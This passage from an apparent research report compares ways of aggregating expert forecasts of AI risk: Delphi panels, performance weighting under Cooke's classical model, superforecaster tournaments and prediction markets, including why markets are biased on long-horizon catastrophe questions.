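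Dissenters have more reason than others to leave. The classic procedure asks them for extra written justification, and they may see little point in trying a third time to persuade a group that has ignored them twice. Direct evidence that they leave more often is scarce. Rowe and Wright mention a study by Bardecki in which people with extreme views dropped out more often than moderates, but its published details were incomplete. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants left before the second round, so losses can be large enough to matter.

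Organisers can check for this fairly easily by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. They can also recalculate the first-round median using only the people who finished. In the example, that median is already 3.5%, so the apparent change between rounds comes entirely from people dropping out.

### Experiments in which influence helped

Becker, Brackbill and Centola ran a larger experiment to find out when influence makes groups more accurate. They asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered three times. Some participants were in networks of 40 and saw the average of their contacts' answers. In some of these networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. The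 remaining participants answered without seeing anyone else's answers.

In the networks with equal contacts, the average member's error fell by 23% and the group median's error fell by 12%. Among people who saw no other answers, the median did not improve significantly. In the networks with a central person, the result depended on that person's first answer. If it pulled the group towards the truth, the median's error fell by 48%, and if it pulled the group away from the truth, the error rose by 32%.

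Becker explains these results with a model that DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which people revise by taking a weighted average:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates seen

The five experts who moved halfway to the median followed a version of this rule with α = 0.5. If everyone in a network has the same α and the same number of contacts, the group converges on its original mean, so the mean does not improve. It improves if more accurate people have a higher α and so move less than the others. In the experiment, people with smaller first errors did revise less, even after Becker controlled for how far they were from the answers they saw. Dalkey's better-informed students had also revised less.

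Even so, the results support one of the critics' points, that the spread of a group's answers became a worse guide to its accuracy. The groups became more accurate, but the standard deviation of their answers fell by 43%, several times as much as the median's error. The median was typically wrong by about three-quarters of a standard deviation at the start and by slightly more than a full one at the end.

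Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, studied conversation instead of an exchange of numbers. At a public event, 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, spent one minute per question agreeing on answers to four of them, and answered all eight again on their own. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain this, because it reduced the error by less than 3% on the questions the groups had not discussed.

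The members of each group moved closer together, as the critics would predict, but the groups moved further apart from one another. Averaging across groups could therefore cancel errors that had spread within them. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants reported that they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and had relied much less on averaging their numbers. Talking about the Eiffel Tower for a minute is very different from forecasting AI risk, but the experiment shows that people can converge and learn at the same time.

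### Which of the helpful conditions a Delphi panel meets

A Delphi panel should have no dominant member, because nobody knows whose answer is whose. For this reason, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) treat Delphi as relatively decentralised in their reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich and Becker's. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that informal discussion works like a network with a central person, so its effect depends on what people believed at the start. But Delphi's organisers are also central, since every expert sees the summary they wrote. They can also influence answers through the form, for instance with pre-filled answers like those in Saeri and colleagues' AI study.

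Whether equal influence improves accuracy depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In the reanalysis by Almaatouq and colleagues, equal influence led to smaller errors when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their centre, but groups in which some members had more influence did better when a few estimates were far higher than the rest. A few extreme estimates can greatly shift the average in a group of equals, whereas a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one of them. This matters more for AI panels that report a mean than for those that report a median.

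A panel also needs its better-informed members to stick to their answers, and no procedure can guarantee that they will. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes difficult questions from tricky ones, which people are likely to answer confidently and wrongly. People may realise that they are guessing on a difficult question and defer to those who know, but on a tricky question the confident people are wrong and the group follows them. In that experiment, the groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning was by people who had admitted to being undecided. An organiser can't tell whether a question about AI catastrophe is tricky without knowing the answer.

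New information seems to help more than a better summary of opinions. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested two changes to the standard feedback, using twenty general-knowledge questions. Telling people where they ranked in the group worked no better than showing the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the usual statistics produced a significant gain in accuracy, and people changed more of their answers. In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, written feedback did not improve on independent estimates, while discussion did, although Becker suspects that there were too few groups to reveal a small benefit from written feedback. A Delphi study that circulates only numbers therefore leaves out what probably helps most. Circulating evidence and arguments as well may improve the estimates, if somebody on the panel has evidence to share.

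An ordinary Delphi study puts all the experts in one panel and gives them one summary, so an error that spreads through the panel has nothing to cancel it. Organisers could instead divide forty experts at random into five panels of eight, keep the panels apart until the last round, and pool the five results. This would also provide a partial test of conformity that doesn't require knowing the outcome. If each panel agreed closely on its own figure but the five figures were far apart, the agreement within each panel would be little evidence that its figure was right. If the five figures were similar, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to feedback, though the experts could still share an error they had held from the start.

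## The case for weighting experts by tested performance

Panel organisers usually can't tell which members are better informed, because experience and self-rated expertise are poor guides. Advocates of performance weighting propose testing members to find out. They think anyone who relies on an expert's probabilities should check the expert first, as an engineer checks a thermometer before using it.

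The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology and set out in a 1991 book. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. If an expert gives many ranges and says each is 90% likely to contain the true value, the analyst can test that claim once the true values are known. The experts therefore answer seed questions from their own field as well as the study's target questions. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

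### How the scoring works

For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert asked about next year's cybercrime losses might answer $15 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion. This means the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that losses will be below $15 billion, a 50% chance they will be below $20 billion, and a 95% chance they will be below $40 billion.

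The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into these intervals with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the analyst works out the shares *s* that actually fell into each interval and measures how far they are from *p*:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*), or the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The table shows some results for ten seed questions.

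| True values in the four intervals | Inside the 90% range | 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer interval. An expert whose ranges contain the truth on two of the ten questions scores about 160,000 times lower than one whose ranges contain it on eight.

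The analyst uses these scores only to weight each expert's answers, not to correct them, so if an expert's estimates are always too low, they stay too low. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", because engineers tend to think that calibrating something means adjusting it.

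Experts could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model adds an information score. The analyst takes the span that covers every expert's answers and the true value, adds 10% at each end, and works out what share *r* of it each of the expert's four intervals takes up. The information score is the average over the seed questions of:

Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*)

Narrower ranges generally score higher. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples for a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

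An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Suppose three experts have the calibration scores in the first, third and fourth rows of the table, and information scores of 0.55, 1.2 and 2. The products are 0.46, 0.12 and 0.00001. The first expert gets 79% of the weight, the second gets 21%, and the third gets practically none despite giving the narrowest ranges.

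Finally, the analyst sets a cut-off and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below it. The analyst usually tries every possible cut-off, pools the remaining experts' distributions each time, scores the pooled answer on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the cut-off with the best result. Often only one or two experts are given any weight. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best performance-weighted answer was the best expert's own answer.

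### Performance weights against equal weights

Most of the data for judging the method come from its own users. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, reviewed 45 expert panels that various organisations had commissioned. Nearly all of the panels used seed questions. Colson and Cooke added 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalyzed 45 studies with 453 experts and found that three-quarters of the experts were poorly calibrated, with scores below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. This supports the advocates' case for testing, because the experts were answering questions about their own fields and there is no obvious reason to expect a panel on AI risk to do better.

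Colson and Cooke first compared performance weights with equal weights on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. Performance weights had the better combined score (calibration times information) in all but one of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of 3.4. This comparison favours performance weights, since the analyst chose them to do well on those questions. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke used cross-validation, setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions, scoring the pooled answer on the remaining 20%, and averaging the results over every such split.

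Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in a thousand. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. When Colson and Cooke averaged over test sets of every size and added 40 studies that Eggstaff and colleagues had analysed earlier, performance weights did better in 54 of 73. These results are good evidence that the seed questions measure a real difference between experts, at least on similar questions.

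The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answer was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one, but its calibration score was about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores within a single panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands. They also cite Eggstaff's finding that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of held-out predictions, so the method seems to improve best guesses too.

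A government planning sea defences might accept slightly worse calibration in return for a range half as wide, but this evidence does not favour performance weights if the aim is calibrated estimates. Equal weighting already removes most of the experts' overconfidence. The equally weighted answer had a calibration score below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. The globally weighted version of the classical model scored below 0.05 in two, even though it was scored on the same questions used to set its weights.

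Equal weighting does well because it averages whole probability distributions, which produces a wide range when experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives 5, 15 and 25 for some percentage and another gives 40, 50 and 60. The average of their distributions has a 90% range from about 6 to 59, which covers both opinions. Averaging the quantiles instead gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a range that excludes both experts' best guesses. Colson and Cooke report that answers pooled this way scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. A Delphi study that averages its experts' lower and upper bounds makes the same mistake, so it could be badly overconfident even if it weights them equally.

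### The critics

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights also did better on questions that were not used to set them. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested the pooled answer on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur about 21% of the time if there were no real difference. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to more of the Delft data. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

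Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance that a coin lands heads at 80% and 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Their predictions fit the data equally well, so if the weights depend on fit, each expert gets half and the pooled forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert's forecast fits the other nine tosses four times as well as the second's. The pooled forecast for heads rises to 68%, which gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the missing toss always gets 32%. Over ten tosses, the pooled forecast looks about 87 times worse than a forecast of 50%.

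The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness in the weights. If the pooled forecast stayed at 68% and were tested on ten new tosses that came up five heads and five tails, it would still look twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. That penalty is fair, because a single toss should not have changed the weights so much. Cross-validation with larger test sets reduces the bias, which is why Colson and Cooke's results deserve more trust than Clemen's. Colson and Cooke also point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those Cooke and Goossens published for the same studies, and that theirs is the only program anyone has checked in detail against the standard software.

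In small studies, scores are still too sensitive to a few answers. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who scores 0.83 on ten questions, and a second whose answers differ only in four medians, which are exactly right. The scoring rule counts a true value equal to the median as in the interval below it, so the second expert's counts across the four intervals become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score falls to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 seed questions instead of the eight to ten that were once standard. But because weights are proportional to scores, the second expert would still get about half as much weight as the first, despite giving better answers.

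Optimising the cut-off may make this worse. Calleo simulated panels with some deliberately miscalibrated experts and tested the pooled answers on new questions. Weighting every expert in proportion to their score reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cut-off gave errors ranging from 6% lower to 1% higher than equal weights. Simulated experts are simpler than real ones, but the results suggest that organisers should use the test to reduce the influence of bad forecasters and avoid relying on only the top one or two experts.

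The method's advantage also depends on having at least one well-calibrated expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, the typical advantage on held-out questions was a factor of 1.5 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.1 otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference.

### What AI panels do instead

No study of AI risk published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighted human experts by their answers to seed questions. Saeri and colleagues admitted people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. Murray and colleagues gave their experts "simple calibration exercises" and had superforecasters question their reasoning, but do not describe using the exercises to set weights. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls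 for structured elicitation "with calibration" and cites Cooke's book, but the practices it lists are formal protocols, training in probability and diverse panels.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) scores its experts against each other. It measures whether they give wider ranges when their answers are further from the consensus, and distinguishes this from calibration against the truth. The measure can reveal careless answers. But if organisers used it to set weights, an expert who was confidently right when everyone else was wrong would lose influence, and panel members would face even more pressure to conform.

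The closest thing to a seed test comes from panels of language models. Lorenz and Fritz asked such panels to estimate how often various AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, withholding one known result at a time. The estimates from the two most advanced models they tested were off by about five or six percentage points on average, far less than simple averages of the other agents' results. Yet the panellists' ranges contained the true figure only 39–80% of the time, depending on the task set, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals. On one of the task sets, the largest error came when the withheld agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. People forecasting the risks of future AI also have to make estimates about systems better than any they have seen.

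*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to AI models answering exam questions. Increasing the seed questions from five to fifty per subject raised the accuracy of the pooled answers slightly, from 85.9% to 87.4%. But the seed questions were of the same kind as the target questions, which is much harder to arrange for AI risk.

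### Choosing seed questions for AI risk

Hanea and Nane consider the best seed questions to be predictions about the target's own field that resolve soon after the experts answer, and the least useful to be past facts from a neighbouring field. The questions should also make experts reason about uncertainty rather than recall facts. Many AI experts follow benchmark results closely, so past scores would make poor seeds. Organisers would need to ask about results that don't exist yet.

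Future benchmark scores are the easiest thing to test experts on, since new ones come out constantly and anyone can check them. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that benchmark results don't translate cleanly into real-world risk. Benchmarks measure AI systems under controlled conditions, whereas harm also depends on things like how attackers and defenders adapt. An expert could therefore forecast benchmark scores well while knowing little about the harm AI might cause.

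Counts of AI incidents are closer to the subject, but they depend on who reports an incident and what counts as one. A rise might reflect more harm or just better reporting, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. The way an incident database counts could also change before a question resolves, as happened with one question in the reef study.

Losses from cybercrime are perhaps the best candidate for testing experts, because they measure actual harm in money and organisations publish regular totals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed forecasters in May and June 2026 about these losses and about the chance of a smaller-scale AI harm event. But cybercrime figures have serious gaps, and most cybercrime may have little to do with AI, so an expert could do well just by extending the existing trend.

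### When one surprise affects every seed question

The chi-square calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. But if AI progresses faster than experts expected, benchmark scores, incidents and losses may all exceed their estimates. Calleo shows that such a shared surprise makes calibrated experts look miscalibrated. In Calleo's most extreme simulation, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have.

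If progress speeds up, the true values for ten questions might fall into a calibrated expert's four intervals as 0, 2, 4 and 4. The expert's calibration score would then be 0.006, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude them. If the ten questions are so closely related that they provide only as much information as five independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction halves the chi-square figure, which raises the score to 0.10, and the expert passes. Meanwhile, someone who always expects rapid progress may have scored well on all ten questions just by being right about the pace of progress.

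Calleo estimates that, in three real studies, 21 seed questions on political violence were worth only about 11 independent ones, 18 on terrorism and conflict about 13, and 20 on oil and economic growth about 11. The exact figures depend on how one models the connections between questions. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions are worth no more than about 15 independent ones. Organisers of an AI panel would do better to choose seeds from different areas, such as chip sales, court cases and fraud losses, and to spread them over several years. Correcting for the connections between questions mainly makes the scores easier to interpret. In Calleo's simulations, it did not make the pooled forecasts more accurate.

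### Whether skill carries over to catastrophe

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Cross-validation doesn't fully test this assumption, because it uses performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others from the same study. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, since they would not have needed experts if those answers were available.

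One obstacle is that the classical model usually deals with quantities, whereas many AI surveys ask for the probability of a single event. A version for events exists, but Hanea and Nane say it needs many more seed questions and few studies have used it. They want seed and target questions to have the same format, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

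AI panels could avoid part of this problem by asking about amounts of harm. Saeri and colleagues already asked for a probability distribution over how severe the harm would be, and organisers could turn such answers into quantiles. But if an expert thinks a catastrophe is less than 5% likely, catastrophic harm lies above that expert's 95% quantile, where the seed test is weakest. The calibration score counts how often true values land above that quantile and ignores how far above it they are. Two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 4% and 0.04% could give identical answers to every seed question and so receive the same weight. The test would be more informative about an estimate of 20%, which falls inside the range the quantiles cover.

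A larger obstacle is that seed questions about benchmarks test only part of what determines the risk. Forecasting next year's scores requires a view on how fast AI is improving, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the systems, whether defences hold and how governments respond. So far, accuracy on short-range questions has also shown little relation to people's estimates of long-range risk, so weights based on that accuracy might not change a panel's estimate much.

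Performance weighting is more likely to work for the smaller steps that make up a risk. An expert who accurately forecasts how often phishing attacks succeed this year can probably help forecast how often AI-assisted ones will succeed next year. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert, and fifteen seed questions would add little to that time.

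Seed questions could also help show whether feedback helps a panel learn or only makes its members conform. Organisers could ask the experts the same seed questions before and after each feedback round, without revealing the answers, and compare the change in their scores with that of a control group that got no feedback. They could do this even if they gave every expert equal weight.

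## The case for prediction markets and superforecasters

A Delphi organiser chooses the panel, writes the summary that everyone sees and decides when to stop. Advocates of prediction markets and forecasting tournaments think most of this is unnecessary. They would let many people forecast, reward those who turn out to be right, and give them more influence next time. Nobody has to manage a consensus, because traders who disagree trade with each other, and in a tournament an algorithm pools the forecasts. Someone who follows the group against their better judgment can expect to lose money or points. This penalty may not stop herding, since the Zurich students converged even though the researchers paid them for accuracy.

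### How a price comes to stand for a probability

A typical contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to get 70 cents on average, so she will buy at 60 cents. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely will bet against it, which costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody wants to trade. People read the resulting price as a probability. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) explains that a price of $60 for a $100 contract implies a 60% probability.

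Whose probability this is depends on how traders bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out the case where traders have logarithmic utility, which makes them limit their bets to avoid ruin. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q* then buys *w*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts, or sells if this is negative. Purchases must equal sales, so:

*p* = Σ *wq* / Σ *w*

The price is the average belief, weighted by money. Suppose the five experts who said 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40% each bring $100 to such a market. The price will be 11.6%, the same as their mean. If the event doesn't happen, the expert who said 40% loses about $32 and the one who said 1% gains about $12, so the first has less influence on the next price and the second has more. A market therefore weights experts by performance without seed questions.

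Manski showed that prices are much less informative if traders don't mind risk. If everyone bets all their money on whichever side looks better, a price of 5 cents means only that people who think the event is more than 5% likely own 5% of the money. The average belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%.

Markets have a good record on short-range questions. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Markets also did better than three poll-based models in the 2024 election, though a single election is a weak test. The large markets gave Trump an average chance of 57–60%, while the models gave 50–51%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction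 Markets* (2026) reports that PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, averaged 53% and had a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for the models (lower is better).

### How the tournament identified superforecasters

The Melbourne group that tested the IDEA protocol was competing against four other teams in the US intelligence agencies' tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. More than two thousand volunteers with university degrees took part in the first year. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Volunteers could update their forecasts until a question closed, and the project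 scored those forecasts for every day the question was open.

After the first year, the project took the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. They went on to beat every other group by a wide margin. Their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had mostly been lucky, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such decline for two years in a row. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, their combined forecasts were about 30% better than the intelligence community's.

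Some of this advantage came from effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. They also had excellent teammates. The experiment had no group of equally good forecasters working alone, so it can't separate the effects of talent and teamwork.

### Whether sharing reasons helped

The project also randomly assigned its other volunteers to different conditions, so it had the control group that the tests of the IDEA protocol lacked. In the first year, some people worked alone. Others worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, much like members of a Delphi panel that circulates only numbers. A third group worked in online teams of up to 25, where they shared news, explained their reasoning and criticised their teammates' reasoning. The website did not systematically display teammates' forecasts.

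The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made at different times, on questions open for at least a month. The scores are averaged over people with and without training in probability, and halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.148 |
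| Year 1, alone but shown others' numbers | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.108 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.220 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the last week of a question, people who saw others' forecasts scored about 9% better than those who worked alone, and people in teams scored about 27% better. Over the whole year, seeing others' forecasts was significantly better statistically than working alone, and working in a team was significantly better than only seeing forecasts. Teams beat individuals in all four years of the tournament. In the second year, working in a team improved both calibration and resolution.

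However, these scores are for individuals, and they can improve while the crowd's average forecast does not. The small benefit of seeing numbers may be only an improvement of this kind. Team members also had extra training in working together, so the exchange of reasons may not explain their whole advantage. Still, this is the best evidence that discussion helps real forecasts, and nobody asked the teams to reach a consensus.

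Trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone on one question. In September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. The teams scored 0.72 on the halved scale, and the people working alone scored 0.66. One surprise proves little about teams, but it shows how hard it is to judge forecasters on rare events.

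### How the project pooled its forecasts

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the pooling method that worked best. It gave less weight to older forecasts and more to people who had been accurate or put in more effort. It then converted each probability into odds (20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4) and combined them:

pooled odds = (geometric mean of the forecasters' odds)^*a*

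The project estimated the exponent *a* from data. If *a* is greater than 1, the formula pushes the pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, anyone who knew all their reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. With *a* = 2, the pooled forecast becomes 84%. The whole method was up to 60% more accurate than a simple mean of forecasts from a control group.

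Extremizing can greatly change an estimate of a rare catastrophe. For the five experts who said 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40%, the formula gives 5.7% if *a* is 1, 1.5% if *a* is 1.5, and 0.4% if *a* is 2. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right exponent. A panel that has shared its reasons should need less extremizing, since its members' estimates already reflect much of the same evidence.

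### Markets against prediction polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues compared prediction markets with what they called prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, forecast alone, or forecast in teams of up to 15. The participants forecast 261 events over two ten-month seasons. The researchers excluded superforecasters so that a few exceptional forecasters could not determine the result.

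In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But when the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by their past accuracy and recalibrated the result, team polls beat the market. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, the closest this experiment came to long-range forecasting.

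Atanasov thinks polls did better partly because they can start giving skilled people more weight after about twenty scored questions, whereas traders have to build up earnings before they gain more influence. An algorithm can also account for how often people update their forecasts. Traders have to judge when they know more than others and should bet heavily, and people are bad at this. In the polls, as in the reef study, self-rated expertise was a poor guide to accuracy.

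Dana and colleagues tested the role of betting more directly by asking traders to state a probability before each order. When they pooled these probabilities with the project's methods, the pooled forecast was at least as accurate as the market price. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from scoring people and weighting them by skill, which organisers can do without a market. But the experimental market had hundreds of traders, and Atanasov concedes that thousands of people betting real money might do better.

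More recently, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, compared its superforecasters with Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, on central banks' interest rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports average Brier scores of 0.135 for the superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket over 1,756 daily forecasts. The company sells forecasts, and many of the forecasts concern the same few meetings, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised experiment.

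### Why markets fail on distant catastrophes

A contract on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 would tie up traders' money for 24 years. Suppose the contract costs 5 cents and a trader is sure the real chance is almost zero. She can bet 95 cents against the catastrophe and collect $1 in 2050, a return of about 0.2% a year. A bond that pays 4% a year would turn the same 95 cents into about $2.44. Even if she is certain there will be no catastrophe, betting against it pays better than the bond only if the contract's price is above 61 cents.

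People who think a catastrophe is likely have to commit much less money. At 5 cents, the contract has a higher expected return than the bond for anyone who puts the chance above 13%, so the price will tend to reflect the views of worried people more than those of sceptics. Antweiler showed that this asymmetry pushes long-range prices towards 50%, and that the bias grows with the time horizon. Page and Clemen found the same pattern in more than 500,000 trades on 1,787 markets. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before the outcome, but for distant events they were too high when the event was unlikely and too low when it was likely.

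Paying interest on open bets could solve much of this problem. The two large exchanges now do so, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market that had paid interest for more than a year and a half had resolved, so he simulated markets with AI models as the traders. Extending the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%.

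These results are encouraging for two-year questions, but AI traders may not behave like people, and two years is much shorter than 24. Even a small bias matters if the event is rare. An error of 0.72 percentage points hardly affects an election forecast, but it would turn an estimate of 1% into 1.7%. The larger biases that Page and Clemen found would make such an estimate useless.

Interest doesn't help with human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is 30% likely still has no financial reason to buy a contract that pays out only when everyone is dead, so the price wouldn't reflect how likely traders think it is. Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of this problem, since the exchange might not survive to pay the winners, and the money might not buy much if it did. Some researchers have proposed markets that settle on later forecasts instead of the event itself, but those need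 a separate argument for why traders would be honest.

### The AI questions people actually bet on

Metaculus, a forecasting website where people compete for points instead of money, has the most direct questions about AI catastrophe. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI. In 2024, the forecast from 384 people was 30%, and the question stays open until 2100. A related question asks whether an AI catastrophe, if there is one, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. In June 2026, the forecast from 329 people was also 30%. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which refers to artificial general intelligence, had a median forecast of 1% and a mean of 13.2% from 70 people in 2024.

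Forecasts on the site are sometimes inconsistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100 on one question, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Both could be right only if about 39 out of 40 such collapses left survivors. Traders in a market could profit by correcting an inconsistency like this, but they would have little reason to do so on questions that resolve in 2100.

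Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi seems to have a market on mass deaths from AI. A Polymarket question on whether American prosecutors would charge an AI with a crime by the end of 2026 had drawn only $38,000 in trades by July, with none in the previous 24 hours, according to Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* Financial questions attract more trading. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 in trades in early November. In October, traders gave a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), but that question concerns investors' losses, not harm from AI systems.

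Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) says that Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars in trades each month, but most of that money is bet on subjects other than AI risk. *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. An exchange may also refuse to host bets on mass death. Polymarket removed a market on nuclear detonations after nearly $1 million in trades, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

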